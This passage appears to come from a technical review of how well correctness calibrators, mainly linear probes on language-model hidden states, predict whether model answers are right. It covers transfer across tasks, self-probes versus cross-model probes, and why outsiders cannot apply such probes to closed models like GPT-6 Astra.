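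If self-prediction has no advantage, one predictor can serve many models. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on graded MMLU answers from eight models and called the result a Generalized Correctness Model (GCM). The GCM reads the question, the answer and the name of the model that wrote it, then scores the answer in the same way as P(True). It is a text-only calibrator because it doesn't use the target's hidden states. The table compares it with copies of Qwen3-8B each trained on one target's answers.

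| Target model | Trained on this target only: AUROC | GCM: AUROC | Trained on this target only: ECE | GCM: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.857 | 0.890 | 0.017 | 0.023 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.811 | 0.865 | 0.037 | 0.029 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.835 | 0.867 | 0.035 | 0.021 |
| Phi-3-mini (new to the GCM) | 0.853 | 0.876 | 0.026 | 0.017 |
| Qwen3-32B (new to the GCM) | 0.876 | 0.877 | 0.022 | 0.029 |

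In the third row, Qwen3-8B predicts whether its own answers are correct, and the GCM still does better. But the GCM was trained on eight times as many answers as each single-target predictor, which may explain much of its lead. Its results on Phi-3-mini and Qwen3-32B are more striking, because it was trained on no answers from either model.

The GCM seems to rely mainly on judging the answer itself. Xiao and colleagues trained a version that reads only the question and the chosen option, and removing the target model's name from its input lowered the AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847. The full written answer also helps, because its wording gives clues to whether it is right.

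All of these predictors are language models that read text. When a fine-tuned copy of the target reads a question, it probably computes much of the same information as the original. But the experiments do not measure how well a probe on the target's original hidden states would have done, particularly at the tokens that contain the answer.

### The model's opinion of its own answer

A model can recall something false in much the same way as it recalls a fact. Obama has strong links to Chicago, so a model may correctly complete a sentence about where he studied with "Chicago" and then also give Chicago as his birthplace. Cheang and colleagues call such errors associated hallucinations. To find them, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the last token of the prompt and measured how much the next-word probabilities changed. They counted a false completion as associated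 if this change was larger than the average for correct completions. About 1,400 of LLaMA's 8,800 false completions met this test.

The probe on the last token's hidden state had an AUROC of 0.93 when the false completions were unassociated, but only 0.69 when they were associated. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 0.92 and 0.63. The probability of the answer token did even worse on associated errors, with an AUROC of 0.49 for LLaMA. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, and only weakly reflect whether the completion is true.

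Part of this overlap comes from how they selected the errors. They picked false completions that depended on the subject's name in a similar way to correct ones, so a probe could be expected to confuse the two. They acknowledge that this affects their measurements of information flow, but point out that other internal measurements, such as the size of the hidden states at the subject's name, also overlap. An AUROC of 0.69 is still above chance (0.5), so the hidden states may carry some information about truth.

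This may explain why the probe on Qwen3-14B gave high scores to errors that the model repeated consistently. If a probe mostly detects confident recall, it will also give high scores to wrong answers that the model recalls confidently.

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, directly separates a model's judgement of an answer from whether the answer is correct. Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered mathematics problems and questions about which actor played a role. For each question, Lu drew eight answers, kept one right and one wrong answer where the model had produced both, and asked the model in a separate turn whether each was correct. Lu then kept only the pairs for which the model was at least 70 percent sure of both judgements. The hidden states came from the last token of each answer, before the model was asked to judge it.

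The models often misjudged their own answers in this sample. Qwen2.5-7B endorsed 1,719 of its 2,307 wrong answers in mathematics, and Llama-3.1-8B rejected 1,853 of its 2,780 right answers about actors. These cases show whether a probe tracks correctness or the model's opinion. A probe that tracks correctness scores the rejected right answers above the endorsed wrong ones, while a probe that tracks the model's opinion does the reverse.

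A probe can follow the model's opinion of an answer and still appear very accurate. As a simplified example, suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and the second is 2 if the model endorses the answer and −2 if it does not. Take 100 answers, of which the model judges 90 correctly. One simple way to build a probe is to subtract the average hidden state of the wrong answers from that of the right ones, which here gives the weights (2, 3.2).

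| Type of answer | Number of answers | Hidden state | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and endorsed | 45 | (1, 2) | 8.4 |
| Right but rejected | 5 | (1, −2) | −4.4 |
| Wrong but endorsed | 5 | (−1, 2) | 4.4 |
| Wrong and rejected | 45 | (−1, −2) | −8.4 |

This probe correctly ranks all but 25 of the 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so its AUROC is 0.99. The 25 misranked pairs are exactly those that combine a right answer the model rejected with a wrong answer it endorsed, so the probe's AUROC on them is 0.

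Results with real hidden states were similar but less extreme. Lu built such a probe on one subject, mathematics or actors, and tested it on the other. Across all eight combinations of model and subject, the probe scored wrong answers that were endorsed above right answers that were rejected in 57 to 87 percent of pairs.

Even when a probe follows the model's opinion, the hidden states may still contain information about the truth. In the example, a probe that gave weight only to the first number would make no mistakes. Lu therefore also compared right and wrong answers about which the model had the same opinion. In the example, this would isolate the first number. With real models, the resulting direction ranked conflicting answers in the wrong order in seven of eight tests within the same subject, the exception being Llama-3.1-8B in mathematics.

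The wrong order can arise if the direction for truth overlaps with a stronger direction for opinion. A difference between averages cannot correct for this overlap, though a trained classifier could. Lu notes that the study does not assess nonlinear or task-adapted predictors. The sample is also limited to confident judgements and to questions that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, so it doesn't show how often this problem would occur with ordinary answers.

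A model's opinion still helps predict correctness when that opinion usually agrees with the truth. This is mildly encouraging for users without access to hidden states, because they can still ask the model for its opinion. But the reply may be a cruder measure than the hidden state. On trivia questions, the probe on Qwen3-14B predicted correctness much better than the model's stated confidence did.

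### Questions on which two models disagree

Ashuach and colleagues looked for model-specific information by comparing two kinds of probe, both trained to predict whether the target model answers correctly. A self-probe uses the target model's own hidden states, while a cross-model probe uses those of another model given the same question. Both use hidden states from the last token of the question, before any answer is generated. The main probes are linear, and small neural networks gave similar results. The main experiments use Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B on three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems.

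On the full test sets, self-probes had no consistent advantage. Gemma's self-probe did slightly better than the cross-model probes on factual questions, but Gemma's hidden states were also usually the best source for predicting the other models. This suggests that Gemma's hidden states contain more useful information about questions in general, much as Qwen2.5-72B was the better judge of both models in the MMLU experiment.

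Model-specific information can be hard to detect on a full test set because models tend to get the same questions right and wrong. In this study, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of factual questions and 75 percent of mathematics problems.

Suppose models A and B are both right or both wrong on 80 of 100 questions, and only one of them is right on each of the other 20. One predictor has a complete record of which questions B gets right but no information about A, so it predicts that A gets the same questions right. It is correct on the 80 questions where the models agree and wrong on the other 20. A second predictor uses some information from A's hidden states and is correct on 75 of the 100 questions, including 15 of those 20.

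| Predictor of A's correctness | 80 agreements | 20 disagreements | All 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact record of B's correctness | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Imperfect information about A | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Coin toss (expected result) | 40 | 10 | 50 |

On the full set, the record of B predicts A's correctness better than the second predictor does, although it contains nothing specific to A. The second predictor's information about A shows only on the disagreements. Ashuach and colleagues therefore trained their probes on all questions but evaluated them only on disagreements. If they had trained only on disagreements too, a cross-model probe could have learned to reverse its prediction, since B is always wrong there when A is right.

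The next table gives the self-probe's AUROC minus the best cross-model probe's, averaged over layers. The results are from an extended experiment that includes a larger model, Qwen-3-32B. HotpotQA is another of the factual datasets.

| Target model | TriviaQA: all questions | TriviaQA: disagreements | HotpotQA: all questions | HotpotQA: disagreements | MATH: disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
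| Gemma-2-9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | +0.021 | +0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.012 | +0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.007 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen-3-32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | −0.006 | +0.015 | −0.009 |

On disagreements, every self-probe had a statistically significant advantage on TriviaQA and HotpotQA. On Mintaka, the third factual set, only Llama's advantage was significant. Without the 32-billion-parameter model, all nine combinations of target model and factual question set showed a significant advantage.

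Ashuach and colleagues summarise the advantage as about 5 percent. This figure appears to be the share of the cross-model probe's remaining distance from a perfect AUROC that the self-probe closes:

(self-probe − cross-model probe) / (1 − cross-model probe).

Gemma's self-probe advantage of 0.034 on TriviaQA is 6.8 percent of the distance between the cross-model probe's AUROC and a perfect score of 1.0. That distance is therefore 0.034 / 0.068 = 0.50, so the cross-model probe was at chance and Gemma's self-probe had an AUROC of about 0.53. The same calculation for the three main models gives self-probe AUROCs between roughly 0.50 and 0.57 on factual disagreements. The advantage was larger at the best layer, between 0.030 and 0.081, but the self-probes still predicted poorly which model would be right.

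One objection to testing only on disagreements is that it handicaps cross-model probes by construction. In the example, an exact record of B's correctness, used to predict A's, scores 0 out of 20, while a coin toss would average 10. The coin has no information about A, so beating a cross-model probe on the disagreements does not by itself show that a predictor has information about A.

The objection does not remove the evidence entirely. The selection can push a cross-model probe below chance only if the probe has learned something about B's success that does not also apply to A. If the probe used only the topic and the difficulty that A and B share, its accuracy would fall towards chance but not below it. An advantage for the self-probe may therefore come from model-specific information in A's hidden states, from model-specific information in B's that misleads the cross-model probe, or from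 both.

Testing the pair in both directions doesn't show which model's hidden states contain the information, because the self-probe can score higher both times even if only B's do. When A is the target, its self-probe is at chance, but the cross-model probe falls below chance. When B is the target, its self-probe is above chance and the cross-model probe is at chance.

A self-probe that clearly beats chance on disagreements is better evidence, but the results there are modest. Even that would not be conclusive, because the question's topic could also contribute to the result. If model A is better at film and model B at geography, the question alone gives a clue to which is right.

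Ashuach and colleagues reply to a related objection, that the questions on which the models disagree are unusual and near the limit of the models' knowledge. They argue that harder questions should hurt both kinds of probe equally, whereas the cross-model probes' performance fell more. This is a reasonable answer to the objection about difficulty, but not to the one about selection, because selection would also hurt cross-model probes more.

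A researcher could test this more directly by training one probe on B's hidden states and another on A's and B's together, then comparing the two on all questions, without selecting any by their outcome. If the second probe did better, A's hidden states would contain useful information that B's lack.

Researchers have a similar dispute about introspection, meaning here a model's ability to predict its own behaviour. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Binder and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on that behaviour did. Song and colleagues object, according to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, and every model is most similar to itself. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reports that a linear probe on the input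 embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, matches the models' own performance on the tasks the paper examines. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) finds that leading models do have privileged access to their own behaviour. These comparisons don't directly measure whether a model can tell that its answer is correct, but the point about similarity may apply there too. If it does, a closely related model could replace the target model for predicting correctness with little loss of accuracy.

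For someone who has to use another model's hidden states, the results on all questions matter more than those on disagreements. Over all questions in the table, the target's own hidden states improve the AUROC by at most 0.021 for one model and not at all for the other three. These figures apply only to predictions made at the end of the question, before the model answers. A probe on the answer tokens could have more model-specific information, which this comparison does not test.

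### Mathematics

In mathematics, self-probes had no advantage even on disagreements. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of a math problem depends on its structure, which any capable model can extract from the text, while the difficulty of a factual question depends more on what a particular model has memorized. Their layer-by-layer results fit this explanation. On factual questions, the self-probe's advantage on disagreements is absent in the lowest layers, appears at around layer 10 to 15 and grows from there, as it might if the model retrieves facts step by step.

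The position of the probe may also matter. The probes read the hidden states at the end of the question, and the models could then write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning and answer text. The hidden states at that point may contain no trace of a mistake the model makes later, in the middle of a calculation.

A probe that reads hidden states closer to the answer can detect such slips. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave Gemma 2 2B three-digit addition problems and read its hidden states at the equals sign, just before the result. In the later layers, one probe predicted the first digit the model would write and another predicted the correct first digit, each with around 90 percent accuracy. Probes trained to predict whether the two digits would match were more than 90 percent accurate on data with equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

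The probes could have learned to do the addition themselves. To check this, Sun and colleagues used other probes to read the two input numbers from the hidden states. These probes recovered the digits with 88 to 100 percent accuracy at an early layer, but probes for the correct sum did well only much later in the model. The researchers conclude that the model had probably computed partial, noisy information about the correct sum and did not fully use it.

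Another model could work out the correct sum just as well, and once Gemma has written the digit, anyone can check it with a calculator. To predict the error before then, the other model would also need to anticipate which wrong digit Gemma will write, or at least which additions Gemma tends to get wrong. The experiments cover only each model's own hidden states, so they don't show how well another model's would do.

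## What happens when the task changes

Researchers trained and tested most of the probes described so far on the same kind of question. In practice, a calibrator trained on trivia may have to score answers about medicine or arithmetic. Its scores can then go wrong in three ways, and recalibration can correct only some of the errors.

### Three kinds of failure

Suppose a calibrator gives every answer a score of either 0.9 or 0.3, and both scores are accurate on its training task. The table shows what might happen on three new tasks, with 50 answers at each score.

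| | Right, of 50 scored 0.9 | Right, of 50 scored 0.3 | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training task | 45 | 15 | 0.81 | 0 |
| The probabilities shift | 30 | 5 | 0.77 | 0.25 |
| The ranking fails | 20 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| The direction reverses | 5 | 30 | 0.23 | 0.55 |

When only the probabilities shift, Platt scaling fully corrects the scores. With a = 0.855 and b = −1.473, it changes 0.9 to 0.6 and 0.3 to 0.1, which reduces the ECE to 0 and leaves the AUROC at 0.77. Xi and colleagues' TriviaQA probe seems to have had this problem on SimpleQA-Verified, where it still ranked answers better than chance but had a worse Brier score than a constant guess.

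If the ranking fails, recalibration can only give every answer the same score, 0.4, so the calibrator needs new training or different features.

A reversed direction still carries information. Platt scaling can recover it with a negative slope (a = −0.855, b = −0.319), which turns a score of 0.9 into 0.1 and a score of 0.3 into 0.6. Temperature scaling can't do this because it divides by a positive number. Isotonic regression can't either, because its function never decreases, so it would give all 100 answers a score of 0.35. Without labels from the new task, the user can't tell that the direction has reversed and will put the most trust in the answers most likely to be wrong.

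The number of labels needed depends on the failure. With 100 labelled answers, a user can estimate the model's accuracy on the new task to within about 10 percentage points, which is enough for a rough correction of the constant b. Fitting the slope as well takes more labels. In the second row of the table, the estimate of 0.6 comes from 50 answers, and its 95 percent interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.74. Labels are less informative still if the model is rarely right, because 100 answers at 6.6 percent accuracy include only about seven correct ones.

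Detecting a strong reversal takes few labels. If the scores were unrelated to correctness, the AUROC on m right and n wrong answers would have a standard error of about

√((m + n + 1) / (12mn)).

With 25 right and 25 wrong answers, the standard error of AUROC at chance is 0.08, so an AUROC of 0.23 would clearly differ from chance. Telling an AUROC of 0.6 from chance takes about 130 labels. These are minimums from sampling theory. Researchers have used 500 labels for Platt scaling and 2,000 for temperature scaling, and retraining a predictor whose ranking has failed may take about a thousand. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* leaves open whether a few labels from a new setting are enough to adapt a predictor.

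### True statements and correct answers

Much of the evidence on transfer comes from probes that tell true statements from false ones. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) distinguishes this work, which concerns the truth of a model's input, from work on the correctness of its output. The labels in the two kinds of work measure different things, though people often cite results on one as evidence about the other.

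In a dataset of statements, a researcher writes the false ones, such as "The city of Paris is in Australia". The model has usually learned facts that contradict them, and a probe can detect the conflict. When Qwen3-14B answers "York", it draws on its own recall, so there may be no conflict to detect. A probe could therefore be perfect on statements and still miss the errors that matter to a user. Failures don't necessarily carry over either, since a probe that breaks down on sentences with "not" may still work on short factual answers, which rarely contain that word.

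### Negated statements

The best-known failure is in classifying statements as true or false. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier for Meta's 60-layer LLaMA-30B, training it on several topics and testing it on another. Using hidden states from layer 56, the classifier judged 82.1 percent of scientific statements correctly. When they negated some of these, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37.3 percent. About half the negated statements were true, and random guessing would have been right about 50 percent of the time.

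A hidden state with two numbers shows how this can happen. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let m be 1 if the things it mentions belong together, like Paris and France, and −1 if they don't. A linear probe computes w₁t + w₂m. In statements without "not", m equals t, and the score is

(w₁ + w₂)t.

In negated statements, m equals −t, and the score is

(w₁ − w₂)t.

Training on statements without "not" determines only the sum of the two weights. If w₂ is larger than w₁, the probe ranks those statements perfectly but puts negated ones in exactly the wrong order.

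Adding negated statements to the training data should reduce w₂. Levinstein and Herrmann added the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies, but accuracy on the negated scientific statements rose only to 56.8 percent. They concluded that the probes had found a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not more generally.

Later results suggest that the failure depends on the model and the layer. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on negated versions of those statements. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four with Llama-3.1-8B and on all six with the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B. The paper counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a low standard, but the improvement with more capable models is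 clear.

Poulis and colleagues trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on statements about which country a city is in. In layers 4 to 10, the AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning the probe almost always ranked false statements above true ones. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both affirmative and negated statements. At layer 7, a direction like m, which changes sign with "not", accounted for about 38 percent of the variation related to truth, and a direction like t for about 10 percent. In deeper layers, the share of t grew relative to that of m. The reversal in early layers doesn't explain the failure described earlier, because Levinstein and Herrmann read only late layers. Bao and colleagues' explanation, that LLaMA-30B did not represent truth consistently, fits better.

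### Harder statements and different prompts

Poulis and colleagues also varied how much work it takes to check a statement, while keeping the facts the same. One set of statements is about how many cities in a list of two are in a given country, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." Another set uses lists of five. A probe trained on the short lists had an AUROC of 0.57 on the longer ones, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the longer lists. The hidden states for the longer lists therefore contained information that the first probe did not detect. The model can probably check a list of two by looking up each city separately, without counting.

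In arithmetic, some apparent failures of transfer may occur because the hidden states contain little information about correctness that a linear probe can read. Probes trained on equations with two operations had an AUROC below 0.65 on equations with three. But when the prompt asked whether the equation was correct, even a probe trained on three-operation equations reached only 0.59 on its own test set. The harder statements are also longer, and Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that length could account for part of the effect.

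Training a calibrator under one prompt and using it under another changes the task, even if the questions are identical. For simple facts, putting "Is the following correct?" before the statement produced probe directions almost at right angles to those found without the question. But the question also helped some probes transfer. It raised the average AUROC of a probe trained on equations with one operation from 0.96 to 1.0 on simple facts, negations and pairs of facts.

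### Probes on a model's own answers

The study closest to an external calibrator's job is *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, in which Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and two other models on seven question sets: TriviaQA, NQ and SimpleQA (general questions), SQuAD (reading comprehension), BioASQ (biology), and SVAMP and GSM8K (mathematics). A language model graded the answers.

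Probes transferred well among TriviaQA, NQ and SimpleQA, but their AUROC fell substantially between most other pairs of datasets. Similarly, Xi and colleagues' TriviaQA probe still ranked answers better than chance on other factual questions. Zhang and colleagues' work, as Azizian and colleagues read it, also fits this pattern, since its probes on reasoning models transferred between similar datasets but failed when the type of reasoning changed.

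Similar question sets may share other patterns besides a signal of correctness. A probe that recognises obscure names can predict errors on both TriviaQA and NQ, but recognising names does not help with a problem about the price of apples. Seo and colleagues' tests on new topics suggested that such patterns account for part of a probe's success. Good transfer between factual sets is therefore useful to a user with factual questions, but it is weak evidence for a general signal of correctness.

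The probe's position doesn't seem to explain the failures. Azizian and colleagues read the last layer, and Kapoor and colleagues had found that probes on frozen last-layer states were weak for open-ended answers. But Azizian and colleagues got similar results from three quarters of the way up the model. They did not, however, read the exact answer tokens, where Orgad and colleagues found the strongest signal.

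### Comparing the directions of two probes

Azizian and colleagues explain the failures by comparing the probes' weights. For two probes with weights w_A and w_B, the cosine similarity is

w_A·w_B / (‖w_A‖ ‖w_B‖).

The cosine similarity between two probes' weights is 1 if the weights point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Most pairs of probes had a similarity below 0.5, but the probes for TriviaQA and NQ had a similarity above 0.7. Probes with more similar weights also transferred better, with a correlation of 0.59.

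"Orthogonal" is a strong word for these directions. A cosine similarity of 0.5 means an angle of 60 degrees, while orthogonal directions are 90 degrees apart. Qwen's hidden states have 3,584 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a similarity of about ±0.02, so a pair at 0.4 has a good deal in common.

A second comparison limited each probe to a few of the 3,584 numbers. Probes for TriviaQA and NQ shared over 30 percent of the numbers they used, while most other pairs shared less than 15 percent. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because when several numbers carry nearly the same information, which of them such a probe uses is somewhat arbitrary.

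Ordinary cosine similarity can also be a very misleading measure of how alike two probes are. Suppose the first number in a hidden state has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 0.01, and the two are uncorrelated. Probe A has the weights (1, 5) and probe B has (1, −5). Their cosine similarity is (1 − 25) / 26 = −0.92, so they look almost opposite. But the second number hardly varies, so both probes rank answers almost entirely by the first.

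Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, correct for this by weighting each direction by how much the test data vary along it. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, the corrected similarity is

w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B).

For probes A and B, the corrected similarity is 99.75 / 100.25, or 0.995. Ying and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct using several kinds of true and false text. The corrected similarity accounted for 98 percent of the variation in how well the probes transferred, compared with 56 percent for the ordinary similarity. Part of this result is nearly guaranteed by the math, because the corrected similarity is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data.

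*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compares probes for lying with probes for sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's mistake. The probes' weights had a similarity of only about 0.1, yet a component shared by both tasks transferred with an AUROC of 0.83 in a Gemma model. So the angles between probe weights don't show that tasks have no common signal, though Azizian and colleagues' AUROC measurements remain good evidence that probes fail on distant tasks.

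### When the label changes its meaning

A probe can also fail because the same label means something different on the new task. Ying and colleagues built an extreme case by telling the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. A true statement then breaks the instruction, so they labelled it as the lie. A probe trained on these labels had its direction reversed, largely because the labels were reversed, and its AUROC on ordinary statements was about 0.28.

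Code gives a less artificial example. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* compares the two kinds of probe described earlier. One predicts whether a program is correct, and the other predicts whether the model's "Yes" or "No" verdict on the program is correct. Two models wrote the programs and then judged them. The problems came from LiveCodeBench, a set of algorithmic puzzles, and BigCodeBench, a set of practical tasks that use software libraries. The table gives the AUROC of the linear probes.

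| Model and label | Trained and tested on LiveCodeBench | LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench | Trained and tested on BigCodeBench | BigCodeBench to LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, verdict | 0.699 | 0.480 | 0.639 | 0.516 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, program | 0.844 | 0.656 | 0.688 | 0.697 |
| gpt-oss-20b, verdict | 0.829 | 0.478 | 0.507 | 0.476 |
| gpt-oss-20b, program | 0.793 | 0.575 | 0.649 | 0.690 |

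Probes for the verdict fell to about chance on the other benchmark, while probes for the program kept some of their ability to rank. The results for gpt-oss-20b may explain the difference. On LiveCodeBench, 80.4 percent of the model's programs passed the tests, but it accepted only 44.6 percent. On BigCodeBench, 45.8 percent passed and it accepted 42.6 percent. Together with the published accuracy of the model's verdicts, these rates imply the following:

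| gpt-oss-20b | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" verdicts that are right | 89% | 59% |
| "No" verdicts that are right | 27% | 64% |
| AUROC of trusting every "Yes" and no "No" | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| AUROC of the probe trained on LiveCodeBench | 0.829 | 0.478 |

A rule that uses only the verdict does almost as well as the probe on LiveCodeBench and fails in the same way on BigCodeBench, so the probe may have learned little more than that rule. The match is approximate because the rates come from one of the study's three data splits, while the AUROCs are averages over all three. The same calculation matches the results for Qwen3-Coder's verdict probe when it is trained on BigCodeBench, but not when it is trained on LiveCodeBench.

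Probes for the program transfer better largely because they detect hard problems, which stay hard no matter who labels them. But hidden states had no clear advantage after the task changed. On BigCodeBench, a probe trained on LiveCodeBench for Qwen3-Coder had an AUROC of 0.656, while the probability the model gave to "Yes" had an AUROC of 0.650 without any training.

As a remedy, the study searched for six directions in the hidden state that control the verdict, so that copying their values from one program's hidden state to another's also transfers the "Yes" or "No". It then trained a probe on those six values alone. When the programming language changed but the benchmark stayed the same, this probe's average AUROC for Qwen3-Coder's verdicts was 0.728, compared with 0.668 for the ordinary probe. The method had no reliable advantage for gpt-oss-20b, and for Qwen3-Coder its AUROC fell to 0.485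 when the probe was moved from LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench.

### One training set or many

A probe trained on one dataset may learn a pattern specific to that dataset instead of a general signal of correctness. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on more varied data helps. They first trained a linear probe for LLaMA-2-7B-chat on TruthfulQA alone, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The probe classified 82.3 percent of answers correctly on TruthfulQA but only 54.4 percent on eight other datasets. On those eight, guessing gives 50 percent, and asking the model itself gave 63.3 percent.

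They then trained on 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task and tested on the same eight datasets, which cover three other kinds. Accuracy rose to 69.2 percent, or 70.5 percent for a simpler probe that uses the difference between the average hidden states of right and wrong answers. Asking the model gave 64.8 percent in this comparison. The variety of datasets mattered much more than the number of examples from each, since ten examples per dataset, or about 400 labels in total, did about as well as 800 per dataset.

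These probes did not predict the model's own mistakes. The wrong answers were either incorrect options from the datasets or, for many of the open-ended tasks, convincing falsehoods written by GPT models. A probe could partly succeed by recognising the style of a GPT model rather than whether an answer is true, and that style would carry over between datasets.

Azizian and colleagues got a more negative result with the model's own answers. Probes trained on six of their seven sets did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that set. They also tried a mixture of probes, in which 16 small networks each score the hidden state and another network weights their scores. It did no better than a single linear probe trained on the same six sets, even when they chose its settings using the test task. Hidden states from different tasks form separate clusters, so the weighting network probably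 had no good basis for weighting the scores on a task missing from its training data.

The two results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that their probe beat both guessing and asking the model. But adding training data from the test sets raised its accuracy from 69.2 to 79.1 percent, so their probe was also substantially less accurate when the task was new. Six datasets may also be too few to separate the general signal from patterns specific to individual datasets.

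Including the target task in the training data removes most of the problem. A single probe trained on all seven of Azizian and colleagues' datasets did only slightly worse than seven separate probes, and Ying and colleagues found that one probe could handle all their kinds of text when trained on them together. One direction can therefore work for many tasks, but a researcher may need labelled answers from each task to find it.

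Bao and colleagues tested whether a probe needs such answers. They trained on simple statements and tested on MMLU exam questions and on 20 answers sampled from the model itself for each TriviaQA question. They report that the probes generalised well and were calibrated on certain tasks. Poulis and colleagues describe this transfer from statements to questions as weaker than the transfer to logical variations of the statements.

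A user without labels from the new task can try to limit the harm by accepting fewer answers. Azizian and colleagues set the cut-offs for accepting an answer with conformal prediction, which uses labelled answers to keep a chosen error rate below a limit. They aimed to accept at most 30 percent of the wrong answers on a task new to the probe.

| Threshold | Wrong answers accepted, average | Wrong answers accepted, 80th percentile | Right answers accepted, average |
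|---|---|---|---|
| The probe's default | 34% | 69% | 52% |
| Standard conformal prediction | 25% | 47% | 56% |
| Version for several tasks | 9% | 23% | 24% |

The standard method stayed within the limit on average but often exceeded it on individual tasks, because its guarantee depends on new answers resembling the labelled ones. The version for several tasks usually stayed within the limit, but it rejected about three quarters of the correct answers.

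## Why the method cannot be applied to a closed model from outside

Someone outside the company that developed GPT-6 Astra, Claude or Gemini can't train a hidden-state calibrator for it, because the hidden states the probe needs as input never leave the developer's machines. More labelled answers can repair many of the failures that appear when the task changes, but they can't replace that missing input.

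### The argument

The conclusion rests on three premises:

1. A hidden-state calibrator needs the target model's hidden states for every training example and for every answer it scores later.
2. The interface of a closed model does not return hidden states.
3. A probe trained on one model's hidden states cannot use another model's instead, because the two models' coordinates differ.

An outsider therefore can't apply the method to a closed model. Hayes and colleagues call such methods "inapplicable to closed-source models", and Ulmer and colleagues make the same point about the BlenderBot calibrator.

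A linear probe computes σ(w·h + b), so it can't score an answer without the hidden state h. If a developer published the weights w and b of a finished probe but no hidden states, outsiders still couldn't score a single answer. A one-time release of hidden states for 10,000 training answers wouldn't be enough either, because outsiders would still lack the hidden states for new answers.

A user of an open-weight model doesn't need to save the hidden states while the model answers. Running the question and answer through the model again produces the same hidden states, apart from small rounding differences. A user of a closed model can't do this, because they have the text but not the parameters that turn it into hidden states.

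Hidden states from another model often have the wrong size for the probe. Qwen3-14B's have 5,120 numbers and Qwen2.5-7B's have 3,584, so a probe trained on one can't compute a score for the other. Even if the sizes match, the probe may not work on the other model. Suppose someone takes a model with two numbers per hidden state, swaps the two numbers everywhere and rearranges the parameters to match. The new model writes the same text, but the hidden state that was (1, 2) is now (2, 1). A probe with weights (1, −1) and b = 0 gives −1 for the old state and 1 for the new one, so its prediction changes from "probably wrong" to "probably right" although the answer is the same.

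Models start training from random parameters, so there is no reason to expect the hidden-state coordinates of two separately trained models to match. A researcher could learn a translation between them, but this again requires examples of the closed model's hidden states. An outsider can also train a new probe on another model's hidden states, but that is a different kind of calibrator, with less direct information about the closed model.

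Hidden-state calibrators may be accurate on closed models, but outsiders can't test this. OpenAI released the parameters of gpt-oss-20b, so Yang and colleagues could train probes on it, as other researchers did for program code. Outsiders can't repeat those experiments on GPT-6 Astra, so they don't know whether a probe would do better or worse there than on open models.

The model's developer can apply the method, because its servers already compute the hidden states of every token when they generate a reply. It could train a probe on these states and run it with almost no extra computation.

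### What the interfaces return

OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of the company's main interfaces, lists ten fields in a reply, none of which contains hidden states. The fields include the answer, the model's name, token counts and, for some models, token probabilities.

Where a model supports token probabilities, the user can request up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position in the answer, each with its log-probability (the natural logarithm of its probability). The limit was 5 in December 2023, according to OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023).

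But OpenAI's most capable models no longer return token probabilities. The table combines the release dates in OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) with the rules in two OpenAI guides, *Using GPT-6* and *Using GPT-6.2*.

| Model | Release date in 2026 | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | None |
| GPT-6 Sol | 22 September | Only with reasoning switched off |
| GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Only with reasoning switched off |
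| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September | None |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 26 October | Only with reasoning switched off |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | None |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 November | None |

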